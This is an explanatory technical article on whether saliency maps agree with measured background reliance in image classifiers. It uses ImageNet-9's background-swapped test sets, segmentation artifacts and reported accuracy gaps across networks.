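# Checking saliency maps against measured background reliance on ImageNet-9

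## What is compared, and why it tests saliency maps

ImageNet-9 is a collection of test photographs in which the object stays the same while its background is removed or changed. Researchers use it to measure how much an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, depends on backgrounds. If accuracy falls when only the background changes, the classifier was using the background. A saliency map is a grid of scores, one per pixel or region, meant to show how much each part of an image mattered to a classifier's output. People often use saliency maps to judge background dependence too, from a single unaltered image. Since both methods assess the same property of the same classifier, the ImageNet-9 measurement can be used to check the map.

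### What a classifier outputs

Take a photograph of an insect on a leaf. The classifier, here always a neural network, turns the pixel values into one number per class, the class score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If S_c is the score of class c, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. With scores of 4 for "insect", 2 for "reptile" and 1 for "fish", the insect gets a probability of about 0.84. If something in the picture raises the reptile score to 5, that probability drops to about 0.27, although the insect score has not moved. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, and accuracy is the proportion of test images for which that class is the right one.

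The photographs come from ImageNet, which holds more than 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Most research uses a smaller part with 1,000 classes, the basis of the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives the split for the 2012–2014 rounds: 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Between 2010 and 2017, the winners' top-5 error, the proportion of images whose true class is missing from the five likeliest guesses, fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. A network could classify some of these images correctly by using the background, since insects in ordinary photographs, for example, tend to sit on leaves.

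*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers rely on image backgrounds. It groups 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images each. To convert a network's 1,000 outputs to these nine classes, *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), a study of how classifiers respond to altered inputs, adds up the softmax probabilities of all the ImageNet classes inside each broad class. Splitting probability between two kinds of beetle therefore doesn't lower the total for "insect".

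### What a saliency map shows

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described an early and simple saliency map. For images close to a particular photograph, a weighted sum of the pixel values approximates the network's insect score. Each weight is the derivative of the score with respect to one pixel, and the map takes its size as the importance of that pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. For a colour image, the map uses the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels at each pixel.

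A bright pixel in this map is one where a small change would shift the insect score a lot. The map doesn't directly measure the effect of replacing a whole leaf, which is a much larger change and closer to what people want to know. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a patch of leaf that counts against "insect" looks the same as one that counts in its favour.

Researchers have since devised many other attribution methods, which are procedures that produce saliency maps. Grad-CAM takes the activations on the coarse grid of the network's last convolutional layer and weights them by gradients. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) evaluated 23 methods, all of which aim to score how relevant each input feature is to the prediction.

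The pixels a saliency map should highlight depend on its purpose. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object, and they entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where the task was to draw a box around it. A map used for localisation should therefore highlight the object, such as an insect. To show whether a network relies on the background, the map should highlight whatever the network used. If the network recognises insects by the leaves around them, a correct map has to highlight the leaves.

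### The common reading of a map

If the map for the insect photograph highlights the leaf, people usually conclude that the model relies on the background. If it highlights the insect instead, they usually conclude that the model has learned the right thing. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026), for example, reports that the Grad-CAM maps for a network that detects plant diseases fell on the diseased spots and not on the background, "confirming that the classifier's decisions are grounded in pathologically relevant visual features".

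Other sources put a number on this reading. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) uses pictures in two halves, one with the feature that should decide the class and one with a feature that may accompany it. The paper reports the percentage of the Grad-CAM map that falls on the first half as a sign of what the output depends on. That percentage was 91.0% for a network trained on data with no misleading correlation and 66.8% for one trained on data with such a correlation. This supports the common reading, since the map shifted in the expected direction when the training data changed. But these artificial pictures are an easy case, because there is no object to cut out of a scene. The benchmark page *Hard ImageNet Dataset* lists accuracy drops after damage to the object alongside the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the object, as if both measured the same thing.

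Xiao and colleagues published saliency maps of two photographs for each of two networks, one of which had learned from images with randomly chosen backgrounds. That network's maps appeared to put more weight on the object, as one would hope.

### Why a background swap is a test

Replacing the leaf and running the classifier again tests the interpretation directly. In the theory of causation, such a change is called an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a "surgical" change in one factor, made so that the outcome can change only through that factor. In the standard example, a barometer's reading is correlated with the arrival of storms because air pressure affects both, but setting the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Leaf and insect likewise appear together in ordinary insect photographs, so a network could classify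 them correctly using only the insect, only the leaf, or both. Putting the same insect on a different background removes this correlation.

The example picture at the start of *Noise or Signal* shows an insect. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified the original correctly. It also classified the background alone as an insect, and it misclassified the insect on a black background or on a background from the next class in the list. The most effective insect background in the study even led a ResNet-50 to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

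Swapping an image's background isolates the background's effect only if nothing else changes. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy by themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare two sets of composite images, made by pasting an object from one photograph onto the background of another. Mixed-Same takes the new background from the object's own class, and Mixed-Rand takes it from a random class. Since both involve cutting and pasting, the remaining difference between them is mainly what the background suggests about the class. Deleting regions, the more common way to test saliency maps, isolates the effect less well. As Hesse and colleagues point out, the output may then change because the network was not trained on images with holes in them.

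A saliency map by itself contains no comparison of this kind. Some attribution methods, such as occlusion, do alter the image internally, but the finished map includes no second outcome that could prove its interpretation wrong. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped distinguish them. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal and gave no information about which was which. In the third, no pictures had a watermark.

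Clark and colleagues scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The networks with the useful watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, while those from the second condition scored 0.89 on both kinds of test set. The maps hardly differed between conditions. With all five attribution methods, a pixel under the watermark received about twice the average score in every condition. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in the watermark's share of the map.

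The maps highlighted the watermark most for networks in the third condition, which had never encountered a watermark and could not have learned to subtract it from the fur underneath. This makes it hard to defend the maps for the second condition by arguing that those networks used the uninformative watermark to subtract it. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow eye-catching structure in the test image. Grad-CAM was not among the five methods, so the result may not extend to it.

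The opposite error also occurs with class-activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) reports on networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs on images where species was correlated with background type. Their maps were strongly concentrated by the paper's own measures. Yet swapping the background flipped roughly three quarters of the predictions, and the networks did no better than chance on a test set without the correlation.

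### One question in three forms

The comparison tests whether a map's background share predicts the model's background gap. The background share is the fraction of the map's total score that falls on background pixels. The background gap is the accuracy lost when backgrounds are swapped, measured as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The two have different units, so a share of 40% should not be expected to produce a loss of 40 percentage points. The common reading requires only that the loss be larger where the share is larger. "Larger" can be relative to three different things, and each requires a separate experiment.

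One comparison keeps the classifier fixed and varies the images. A single network processes the same insects on backgrounds from their own class, from random classes and from the next class. Its accuracy differs between these sets, and the comparison tests whether its average background share differs with it. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) ran this comparison on ImageNet-9.

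One can also keep the images fixed and vary the classifier. The background gaps that Xiao and colleagues measured range from 6 to 22 points, which leaves plenty of variation to predict. If the common reading holds, networks with larger gaps should also have larger average shares. Someone choosing between two networks would want to know whether they do.

The person looking at one map of one insect needs to know whether the map picks out the photographs on which this particular network will fail. Accuracy is too coarse for a single image, because the prediction is either right or wrong. The swap effect is a finer measure. It is the change in the network's score for one object when only the background is replaced. Lei You uses the probability of the true class as the score, and counts an image as background-reliant if the network gets it right on Mixed-Same and then, on Mixed-Rand, either changes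 its prediction or lowers the true-class probability by at least 0.20.

A map can pass in one of these forms and fail in another, as in the invented example below. The loss is the drop in the probability of "insect" after the swap.

| Photograph | Network A: background share | Network A: loss | Network B: background share | Network B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.50 |
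| 3 | 50% | 0.00 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Average | 40% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.50 |

The map ranks the two networks correctly, since B has both the larger average background share and the larger average loss. Within each network, though, it ranks the photographs in exactly the reverse order of their losses, and the photograph with the most score on the background loses the least. Someone who had seen only the averages would wrongly trust the map on photograph 3.

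Conversely, an attribution method might rank the photographs correctly within every network but rank the networks wrongly. This can happen if the method spreads its scores more widely in one architecture than in another, which adds a constant to every share in the first. The behavioural measure is also hard to compare across networks. Hesse and colleagues note that the size of an output change depends on the network's calibration, meaning how well its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, so a fall of 0.20 may not mean the same thing in two networks.

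## How the ImageNet-9 variants are made and what each leaves in the image

The background gap and the background share both depend on a boundary between object and background. Xiao and colleagues used software to draw this boundary in thousands of photographs, so some boundaries are wrong, and the errors carry over into the test images. Several variants also keep information about the object that a reader would expect them to remove, such as its outline or size.

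### Selecting the photographs

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with beetles under insects and insects under animals. Xiao and colleagues formed each broad class by grouping the ImageNet classes that share an ancestor in this hierarchy. The groups are uneven, with 116 ImageNet classes in "dog" and 16 in "fish". "Carnivore" covers 35 classes of carnivores other than dogs. They used broad classes because too few photographs in each original class have a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is.

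The researchers kept only photographs with exactly one bounding box, as most photographs with boxes have. For variants that need the object's exact outline, they also required that more than half of the box remain after the cropping that precedes classification, and that the segmentation software run without failing. For variants that show only the background, they excluded photographs whose box covered more than 90% of the image, because the result would be almost entirely a black rectangle.

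They then checked the test images by hand and removed cut-outs that included much of the old background or missed the object altogether. They also removed background images that still showed a member of the class, which happens when, for example, only one of two dogs has a bounding box. Finally, they discarded images at random until all classes and variants were the same size. That left 4,050 test images in each variant and 5,045 training images per class. They did not clean the training images by hand, which matters for the leakage test below.

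The boxes seem fairly reliable. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how object size and position affect classifiers, compared ImageNet's boxes with those from Grounding DINO, a newer object detector. It scored each pair by dividing the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The average across all 1,000 classes of the validation images was 0.87, although 139 classes fell below 0.8. The study concludes that backgrounds contain a negligible number of stray objects from the foreground class.

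### Cutting out the object and filling the hole

A box around an insect also contains a good deal of leaf. To find the insect itself, Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm that Rother, Kolmogorov and Blake published in 2004. GrabCut starts from a rectangle and treats everything outside it as background. It fits one statistical model to the colours of the background and another to the colours of the presumed object. It then labels every pixel inside the rectangle as object or background so that a total cost is as low as possible, refits the colour models to the new labels, and repeats. In simplified form, the cost is

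$$E = \sum_i D_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,[a_i \neq a_j]$$

where a_i is the label of pixel i. The first term is high when a pixel's colour is unlikely under the model for its label. The second runs over neighbouring pixels and adds w_ij wherever two neighbours have different labels. Because w_ij is small where the colour changes sharply, the boundary tends to follow visible edges.

The formula also explains typical mistakes. When a green insect sits on a green leaf, the two colour models are nearly the same, so the cut-out may include some of the leaf. Thin parts such as legs and antennae have a long boundary around few pixels, so the segmentation that minimizes the formula often leaves them out. These errors affect both the test images and the background share. If the foreground mask omits a leg, a saliency map that correctly highlights the leg gets a higher background share.

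Only-BG-T replaces the object with background from the same image. Xiao and colleagues take the largest horizontal or vertical strip that lies entirely outside the object's bounding box, repeat it until it covers the whole image, and copy the part that falls inside the box into the original. They decided against inpainting, in which a neural network fills the hole with plausible content, because the network might have learned, for example, that insects are what most often appear on flowers, and put one back.

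The table lists the unaltered set and the seven variants.

| Variant | Object | Background | How the object was found | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not needed | How accurate is the model on ordinary photographs? |
| Only-BG-B | Whole box black | Unchanged | Bounding box | Can the model name the class without the object? |
| Only-BG-T | Whole box covered with tiled background | Unchanged | Bounding box | Can it do so without a black rectangle in the picture? |
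| No-FG | Black within its outline | Unchanged | GrabCut | How much do background and outline reveal together? |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | GrabCut | Is the object enough by itself? |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | GrabCut | How accurate is the model on composites whose background fits? |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | GrabCut | How accurate is it when the background gives no clue? |
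| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class | GrabCut | What happens when the background always suggests a wrong class? |

Xiao and colleagues explain in a blog post that Mixed-Next numbers the classes from 1 to 9 and gives objects of class 9 backgrounds from class 1. In Mixed-Rand, the random class can be the object's own, which should happen in about one image out of nine. If these cases were excluded, the background would carry information about the object's class, because leaves would count as evidence against "insect". Including them makes the background gap slightly smaller than the loss from a wrong background. If a background of the wrong class lowers a network's accuracy by 9 points on average, Mixed-Rand should lower it by about 8.

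The paper and the blog post differ on where the composites' backgrounds come from. In the paper, they come from Only-BG-T, where tiles have replaced the entire box around the removed object. In the blog post, they come from segmentation with OpenCV, the software library that contains GrabCut. If the paper is right, a composite shouldn't show the removed object's outline, though it may show seams from the tiling. The abstract of the version that Xiao and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2021 matches the preprint's, except that it rounds the misclassification rate under the most misleading backgrounds from 87.5% to 88%.

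### Outline and size in the background-only images

No-FG removes the insect's colours and texture but leaves an insect-shaped black area. A person could often name the object from its shape alone. *OAMixer* (2022), which tests a modified vision transformer on ImageNet-9, calls it "controversial" whether a good model should classify these images correctly, since the object's "shadow" is still there. No-FG also blacks out only what GrabCut found, so if GrabCut missed a leg, that leg stays visible.

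The two Only-BG sets hide the object's outline by removing its whole bounding box, but the size and shape of the box differ between classes.

Xiao and colleagues estimated how much this reveals by testing networks that had little opportunity to learn from backgrounds. One was trained on Only-FG, where every background is black, and another on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds are unrelated to the label. If such a network classifies background-only images better than chance (11.1% for nine classes), either some trace of the object must be helping it or some of the original background must have remained in its training images. The percentages are accuracies.

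| Training images | Only-BG-B | Only-BG-T | No-FG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only-FG | 23.6 | 22.6 | 27.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 15.3 | 14.6 | 26.7 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the roughly 23% accuracy in the first row to the size of the box. They suggest that the Mixed-Rand network does worse, at about 15%, because object size is harder to learn when every training image has a busy background. Even 15% is better than chance, since the accuracy of pure guessing on 4,050 test images varies by only about half a point.

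The first row may overstate the effect of size, however. Tiling makes the edges of the box much harder to see than black fill does, so a network that relied on the box should do clearly worse on Only-BG-T, but it lost only one point. The leak could also come from the training data, because no one had removed cut-outs with large pieces of background attached. A network trained on Only-FG could have learned what leaves look like from the edges of badly cut insects. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but the leak is modest in either case, since a network trained on Only-BG-T itself reached 50.3% on that test set.

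No-FG reveals more about the object than the Only-BG sets do because it keeps the object's outline. The Mixed-Rand network's accuracy is 11 to 12 points higher on No-FG than on the Only-BG sets. No-FG also keeps the real background inside the box around the object, but that should matter little to a network that has learned to ignore backgrounds.

A network trained on IN-9L, the larger training set with all ImageNet photographs of the nine classes, gained even more. It scored 34.0% on Only-BG-B and 55.8% on No-FG, a difference of nearly 22 points. The paper's text gives this difference as about 13 points, which doesn't match its own table. About 13 points is instead this network's lead on No-FG over one trained on the smaller Original set. Part of this network's gain could come from the extra background around the object, so the 22 points don't cleanly measure the use of shape.

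### Edges and remnants in the composites

The composites have the opposite problem. They are meant to keep the object and remove its old background, but the cutting does neither perfectly. *ImageNet-D* (2024), which introduces a test set of computer-generated images, describes the result as "object deformation and dislocation". For example, a bird cut from its branch hangs in the air, and its feet are missing if the mask didn't include them.

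These faults can lower accuracy substantially. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 falls from 96.2% on Original to 82.3% on Mixed-Same, although the background still comes from the right class. Faulty cutting may not explain the whole drop, since "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes and an ostrich can be pasted onto a duck's pond. The 13.9-point drop is more than twice the network's background gap of 6 points. That gap would be about 20 points if it were measured from Original instead of Mixed-Same.

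The comparison works best when both composites contain exactly the same object in the same place. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how classifiers use visual cues, pairs a Mixed-Same image with a Mixed-Rand image only if the object's identifier and position match. Both images are then missing the same legs and keep the same rim of leaf from the original photo.

The same fault can affect the two images differently. A rim of leaf left around an insect is still a cue for "insect" on a Mixed-Rand background, which would help the network and make the gap too small. But the rim blends in better on another insect background than on a road or the sea, so the cut is more conspicuous in Mixed-Rand, which could make the gap too large. Nobody appears to have measured either effect on ImageNet-9, so a difference of a point or two between networks is weak evidence that one depends on backgrounds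 more than the other.

Better cut-outs would reduce both effects. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) replaces GrabCut with object masks from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level annotations. It also provides human ratings of image quality, which let researchers leave out poor composites. *Corner Cases* widens each object mask before an inpainting program fills the hole, so that no rim of the object remains. The filled backgrounds still held cues that helped a model predict their label.

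Poor masks can also distort a computed background share. *Inference Dynamics* recovers the foreground mask from the Only-FG image, where the object remains visible and the background is black, and counts all pixels outside the mask as background. The mask therefore includes every GrabCut error. Black parts of an object, such as a black wing case, can also be mistaken for background because they have the same colour as the removed pixels.

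### Black fill as a changed input

In Only-BG-B, No-FG and Only-FG, the removed region is black. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 processes black as it does any other colour, not as missing data, and the border between the black region and the rest of the picture is a strong edge.

The fill affects accuracy on ImageNet-9. Only-BG-B and Only-BG-T contain the same real background, and the tiles only repeat parts of it, but the network trained on Original scored 32.9% with the black box and 40.5% with the tiles. A network trained on Only-BG-B scored 54.3% with the black box and 42.5% with the tiles. Its training images all contained black boxes, and it may also have learned to use their shape. A low score on Only-BG-B can mean either that a network makes little use of backgrounds or that black rectangles interfere with its classification.

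Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this disturbance in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. When half of each image was black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", evidently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture.

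ImageNet-9 images are a milder case because each has one connected black region rather than scattered squares. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out squares covering growing portions of ImageNet photographs and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all portions. The average was 0.18 when they removed squares in random order and 0.34 when they removed the most important ones first. Removing the important squares first reduced accuracy less because those squares lie together, which leaves the blacked-out area less scattered.

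A single connected region has a recognisable shape, though, and black may also be the right colour, so a black patch in the shape of sunglasses looks a lot like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks that followed their outlines. For comparison, they cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which keeps the masked area the same size but destroys the outline. They ran both tests with black fill, with grey fill, and with their own method, layer masking, which keeps the hidden region out of the computation at every layer of the network. For sunglasses and obelisks, covering the object reduced accuracy much less with black or grey fill than with layer masking.

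A correct answer on No-FG can therefore come from the silhouette, and a researcher who credits it to the background will overestimate background reliance. Black fill can also lead to an underestimate. With black fill, the network often mistook the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for a black grouse. That mistake doesn't matter when the correct answer is "bird", but black fill could also change a prediction from one broad class to another, which would make the background seem less useful than it is. On Only-FG images, where the area around the object is black, a saliency map can even assign scores to the black pixels.

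Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal. They divide an image into square patches and process each as a token, so one can leave out a region's tokens without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends transformers for attribution studies for the same reason. But the method removes only whole patches, so it can't follow the outline of an insect, and it doesn't work on the convolutional networks that produced most of the original ImageNet-9 results.

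The remedies for convolutional networks also have drawbacks. Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 handles missing squares much better if it is trained on images that have them, but Balasubramanian and Feizi object that the retrained network is no longer the one under study. Their tests also showed that a network trained with grey patches may still use the shape of the mask. More realistic fills bring back the problem of inpainting, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that they are often complex and can introduce artefacts. Xiao and colleagues also tried blurring the background instead of blacking it out. Accuracy was then between the results for Only-FG and Mixed-Same, because blurring preserves colours such as the green of leaves.

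## Measuring background reliance from accuracy

The background gap, which Xiao and colleagues call the BG-Gap, is a network's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. They tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which correctly classified 82.3% of the Mixed-Same images and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images, a gap of 6.0 percentage points. With 4,050 images in each set, that is about 243 fewer correct answers when the background no longer has to match the object's class. The gap could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower with a different sample of photographs.

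### Why the comparison starts from Mixed-Same

The same network lost 19.9 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, but only 6.0 of them came with randomizing the background's class. The other 13.9 came with cutting and pasting. Measuring from Original would therefore exaggerate the network's reliance on backgrounds, and it would make some very different networks hard to tell apart. The table gives some of the 2020 results as percentages. IN-9L is the larger training set that covers only the nine broad classes.

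| Network | Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |

Between Original and Mixed-Rand, the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L lost 20.7 points of accuracy, slightly more than the one trained on ImageNet. But only 6.4 of those points were due to cutting and pasting, and the other 14.3 were due to the background's class.

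Across the study, the gaps ranged from 6 to 14 points for ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason for this difference but didn't find it. Training on the same photographs with 144 narrow classes instead of 9 broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Varying the amount of training data from a quarter of the basic ImageNet-9 training set to four times its size hardly changed the gap.

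### Gaps of more recent networks

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) contains newer figures. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers pre-trained on unlabelled images. SWAG is another kind of pre-training, and Last Layer Ensemble is a method for making a network rely less on misleading cues. iFAM is the paper's own system.

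| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 98.3 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| SWAG with Last Layer Ensemble | 98.0 | 92.5 | 88.3 | 4.2 |
| iFAM | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |

All five networks do much better on Mixed-Rand than the 2020 ResNet-50, but most of the improvement is unrelated to the background's class. The large DINOv2 loses only 2.8 points from cutting and pasting, a fifth of what the ResNet-50 lost, but its background gap is nearly as large as the ResNet-50's. More pre-training data doesn't guarantee a small gap, since both DINOv2 networks have larger gaps than the ResNet-152.

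iFAM works in two stages. One part of the network selects the image patches that seem to belong to the object, and another part classifies the image from those patches alone. The second part can't use anything outside the selection, yet a gap of 2.4 points remains. The likely cause is the selection itself. The part that makes it processes the whole image, so a new background can change which patches it picks, and patches on the object's edge contain some background anyway.

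Small differences between papers mean little, because networks with the same name can differ in how they were trained. For example, *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) lists a ResNet-50 with a gap of 7.3 points, taken from earlier reports, while the ResNet-50 in the table of 2020 results has a gap of 6.0.

### Background alone, average loss and worst case

People also use "background reliance" for a network's accuracy on backgrounds alone, usually on Only-BG-T, but this is a different property from the accuracy it loses when the background doesn't match the object. EfficientNet-b0 scored 11.9% on Only-BG-T, about the same as guessing among nine classes, yet it lost 11.9 points when the background didn't match. ResNet-50 scored higher on backgrounds alone, at 17.8%, but lost only half as much. A background cue too weak to identify the class by itself may still change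 the prediction when the object is hard to recognise.

Xiao and colleagues also measured the worst case by searching, for each object, for a background that would make the network predict the background's class. They found one for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds were far more effective than others. For 66.6% of the non-insect objects, at least one insect background made the network predict "insect", and the single most effective insect background did so for 52%.

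A figure like 87.5% depends heavily on how many backgrounds the search includes. The ImageNet-9 test set has 3,600 backgrounds from other classes for each object. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the network, independently of the others, at least one would succeed for 97% of the objects. Real backgrounds don't succeed independently, but the calculation shows how a network with a gap of a few points can still be easy to fool.

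The average and the worst case can rank networks in opposite orders. In Paul and Chen's comparison, BiT, a large convolutional network, had the smallest gap at 4.6 points, compared with 6.8 for a large vision transformer and 7.3 for the ResNet-50. But on the public ImageNet-9 challenge, which uses backgrounds chosen to mislead, BiT was the least accurate at 3.8%, compared with 20.0% for the vision transformer and 22.3% for the ResNet-50.

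Searching separately for each network also gives each one a different test. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, fixed the difficult backgrounds in advance instead. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. There are 40,320 ways to pair each kind of object with its own kind of background. Li used twenty classifiers to find the hardest pairing, which put aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, and then tested other classifiers on that pairing with new photographs.

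Of the 20 test classifiers, 14 had almost the same accuracy when Li pasted objects back into their own photographs. Those 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. This 6.6-point drop is in addition to any accuracy already lost to random backgrounds. Aeroplanes and trucks account for much of the drop. Without those objects and their two backgrounds, the drop across all 20 classifiers was about 3 points.

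### Images that needed their background

Xiao and colleagues also sorted individual photographs by comparing three predictions. They used the prediction on Mixed-Rand to represent what the object suggests, and the prediction on Only-BG-T to represent what the background suggests.

| Category | Original | Mixed-Rand | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Background and object required | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
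| Background fools | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Background and object fool | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Background irrelevant | Same result as on Mixed-Rand | Same result as on Original | Either |

For a network trained on the smaller Original set, about 35% of the photographs fell into the two "required" categories. Only about 3% were cases of "background fools", where the network would have recognised the object if not for its real background.

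The 35% is probably too high, because it comes from a comparison with Original. This network scored 86.0% on Original and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, a drop of 32.4 points. That drop is roughly the 35% of photographs it newly got wrong minus the few it newly got right. But the network scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same, so 12.2 of the 32.4 points were lost even when the new background came from the same class. It may have got many of the photographs counted as needing their background wrong only because the object was damaged. Comparing Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand would remove most of this problem.

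The 35% does not apply to networks in general either. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 19.9 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, so its proportion could be considerably lower.

### Better at recognising backgrounds, less affected by them

Xiao and colleagues found that the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand tended to shrink as ImageNet accuracy rose, even though more accurate networks were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, as measured by Only-BG-T. Accuracy on the composites rose faster than accuracy on Only-BG-T.

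*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in 32 networks. The researchers covered the object in each image with white and had the networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A small ResNet-18 classified 0.89% of the images correctly, and the most accurate network, a ResNeXt-101, classified 5.88% correctly. When they kept the object and replaced the background, the more accurate networks lost less accuracy.

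The two results are consistent if the network adds evidence from the object to evidence from the background. Suppose there are only two classes, "insect" and "vehicle", and in a weak network the insect alone puts the "insect" score 1 point ahead. A leaf background adds 2 points to that lead, and a road background subtracts 2. The lead is then 3 on the leaf and −1 on the road, so swapping the background changes the prediction.

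In a strong network, the insect gives a lead of 5, and the leaf or road shifts it by 3. Swapping the background cuts the lead from 8 to 2, so the prediction stays right. This network distinguishes leaves from roads more sharply than the weak one, so it would do better on backgrounds alone. It loses no accuracy from the swap because it has improved even more at recognising insects.

Newer results mostly agree. Li ranked the tested classifiers by ImageNet accuracy and by how much accuracy they lost on the hardest pairing. The rank correlation was −0.91 on the photographs used to choose the pairing and −0.80 on new ones. A correlation of −1 would mean that the less accurate of any two classifiers always lost more. There are exceptions, though. DINOv2 scores higher on Original than the ResNet-152 but has a larger gap. Among the ImageNet-trained networks of 2020, two had higher ImageNet accuracy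 than ResNet-50 but gaps of 8.7 and 7.8 points.

### Changes that cancel and changes without a flip

The background gap counts only the balance of right and wrong answers:

$$\text{background gap} = 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{lost}} - n_{\text{gained}}}{N}$$

Here n_lost is the number of objects that the network gets right on Mixed-Same and wrong on Mixed-Rand, n_gained is the number that it gets wrong on Mixed-Same and right on Mixed-Rand, and N is the total number of objects. A difference of 243 between n_lost and n_gained could mean that the network lost 243 objects and gained none, or that it lost 543 and gained 300. In the second case, changing the background affected 843 answers, more than three times as many as in the first.

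An extreme example is a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Next, where each object's background comes from the following class. The network relied heavily on backgrounds. It scored 78.1% on Mixed-Next, where the backgrounds followed the pattern it had learned. Backgrounds from the object's own class misled it, so it scored lower on Mixed-Same (48.5%) than on Mixed-Rand (53.3%). Its gap is therefore −4.8 points, and anyone looking only for large positive gaps would wrongly conclude that it ignores backgrounds.

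A positive gap doesn't prove that a network learned ordinary backgrounds in training. A network trained only on objects against black scored 47.6% on Mixed-Same and 35.9% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.8 points. Some of its training objects may have had pieces of background attached. Some backgrounds may also resemble the objects found there, as when a green insect sits on a green leaf.

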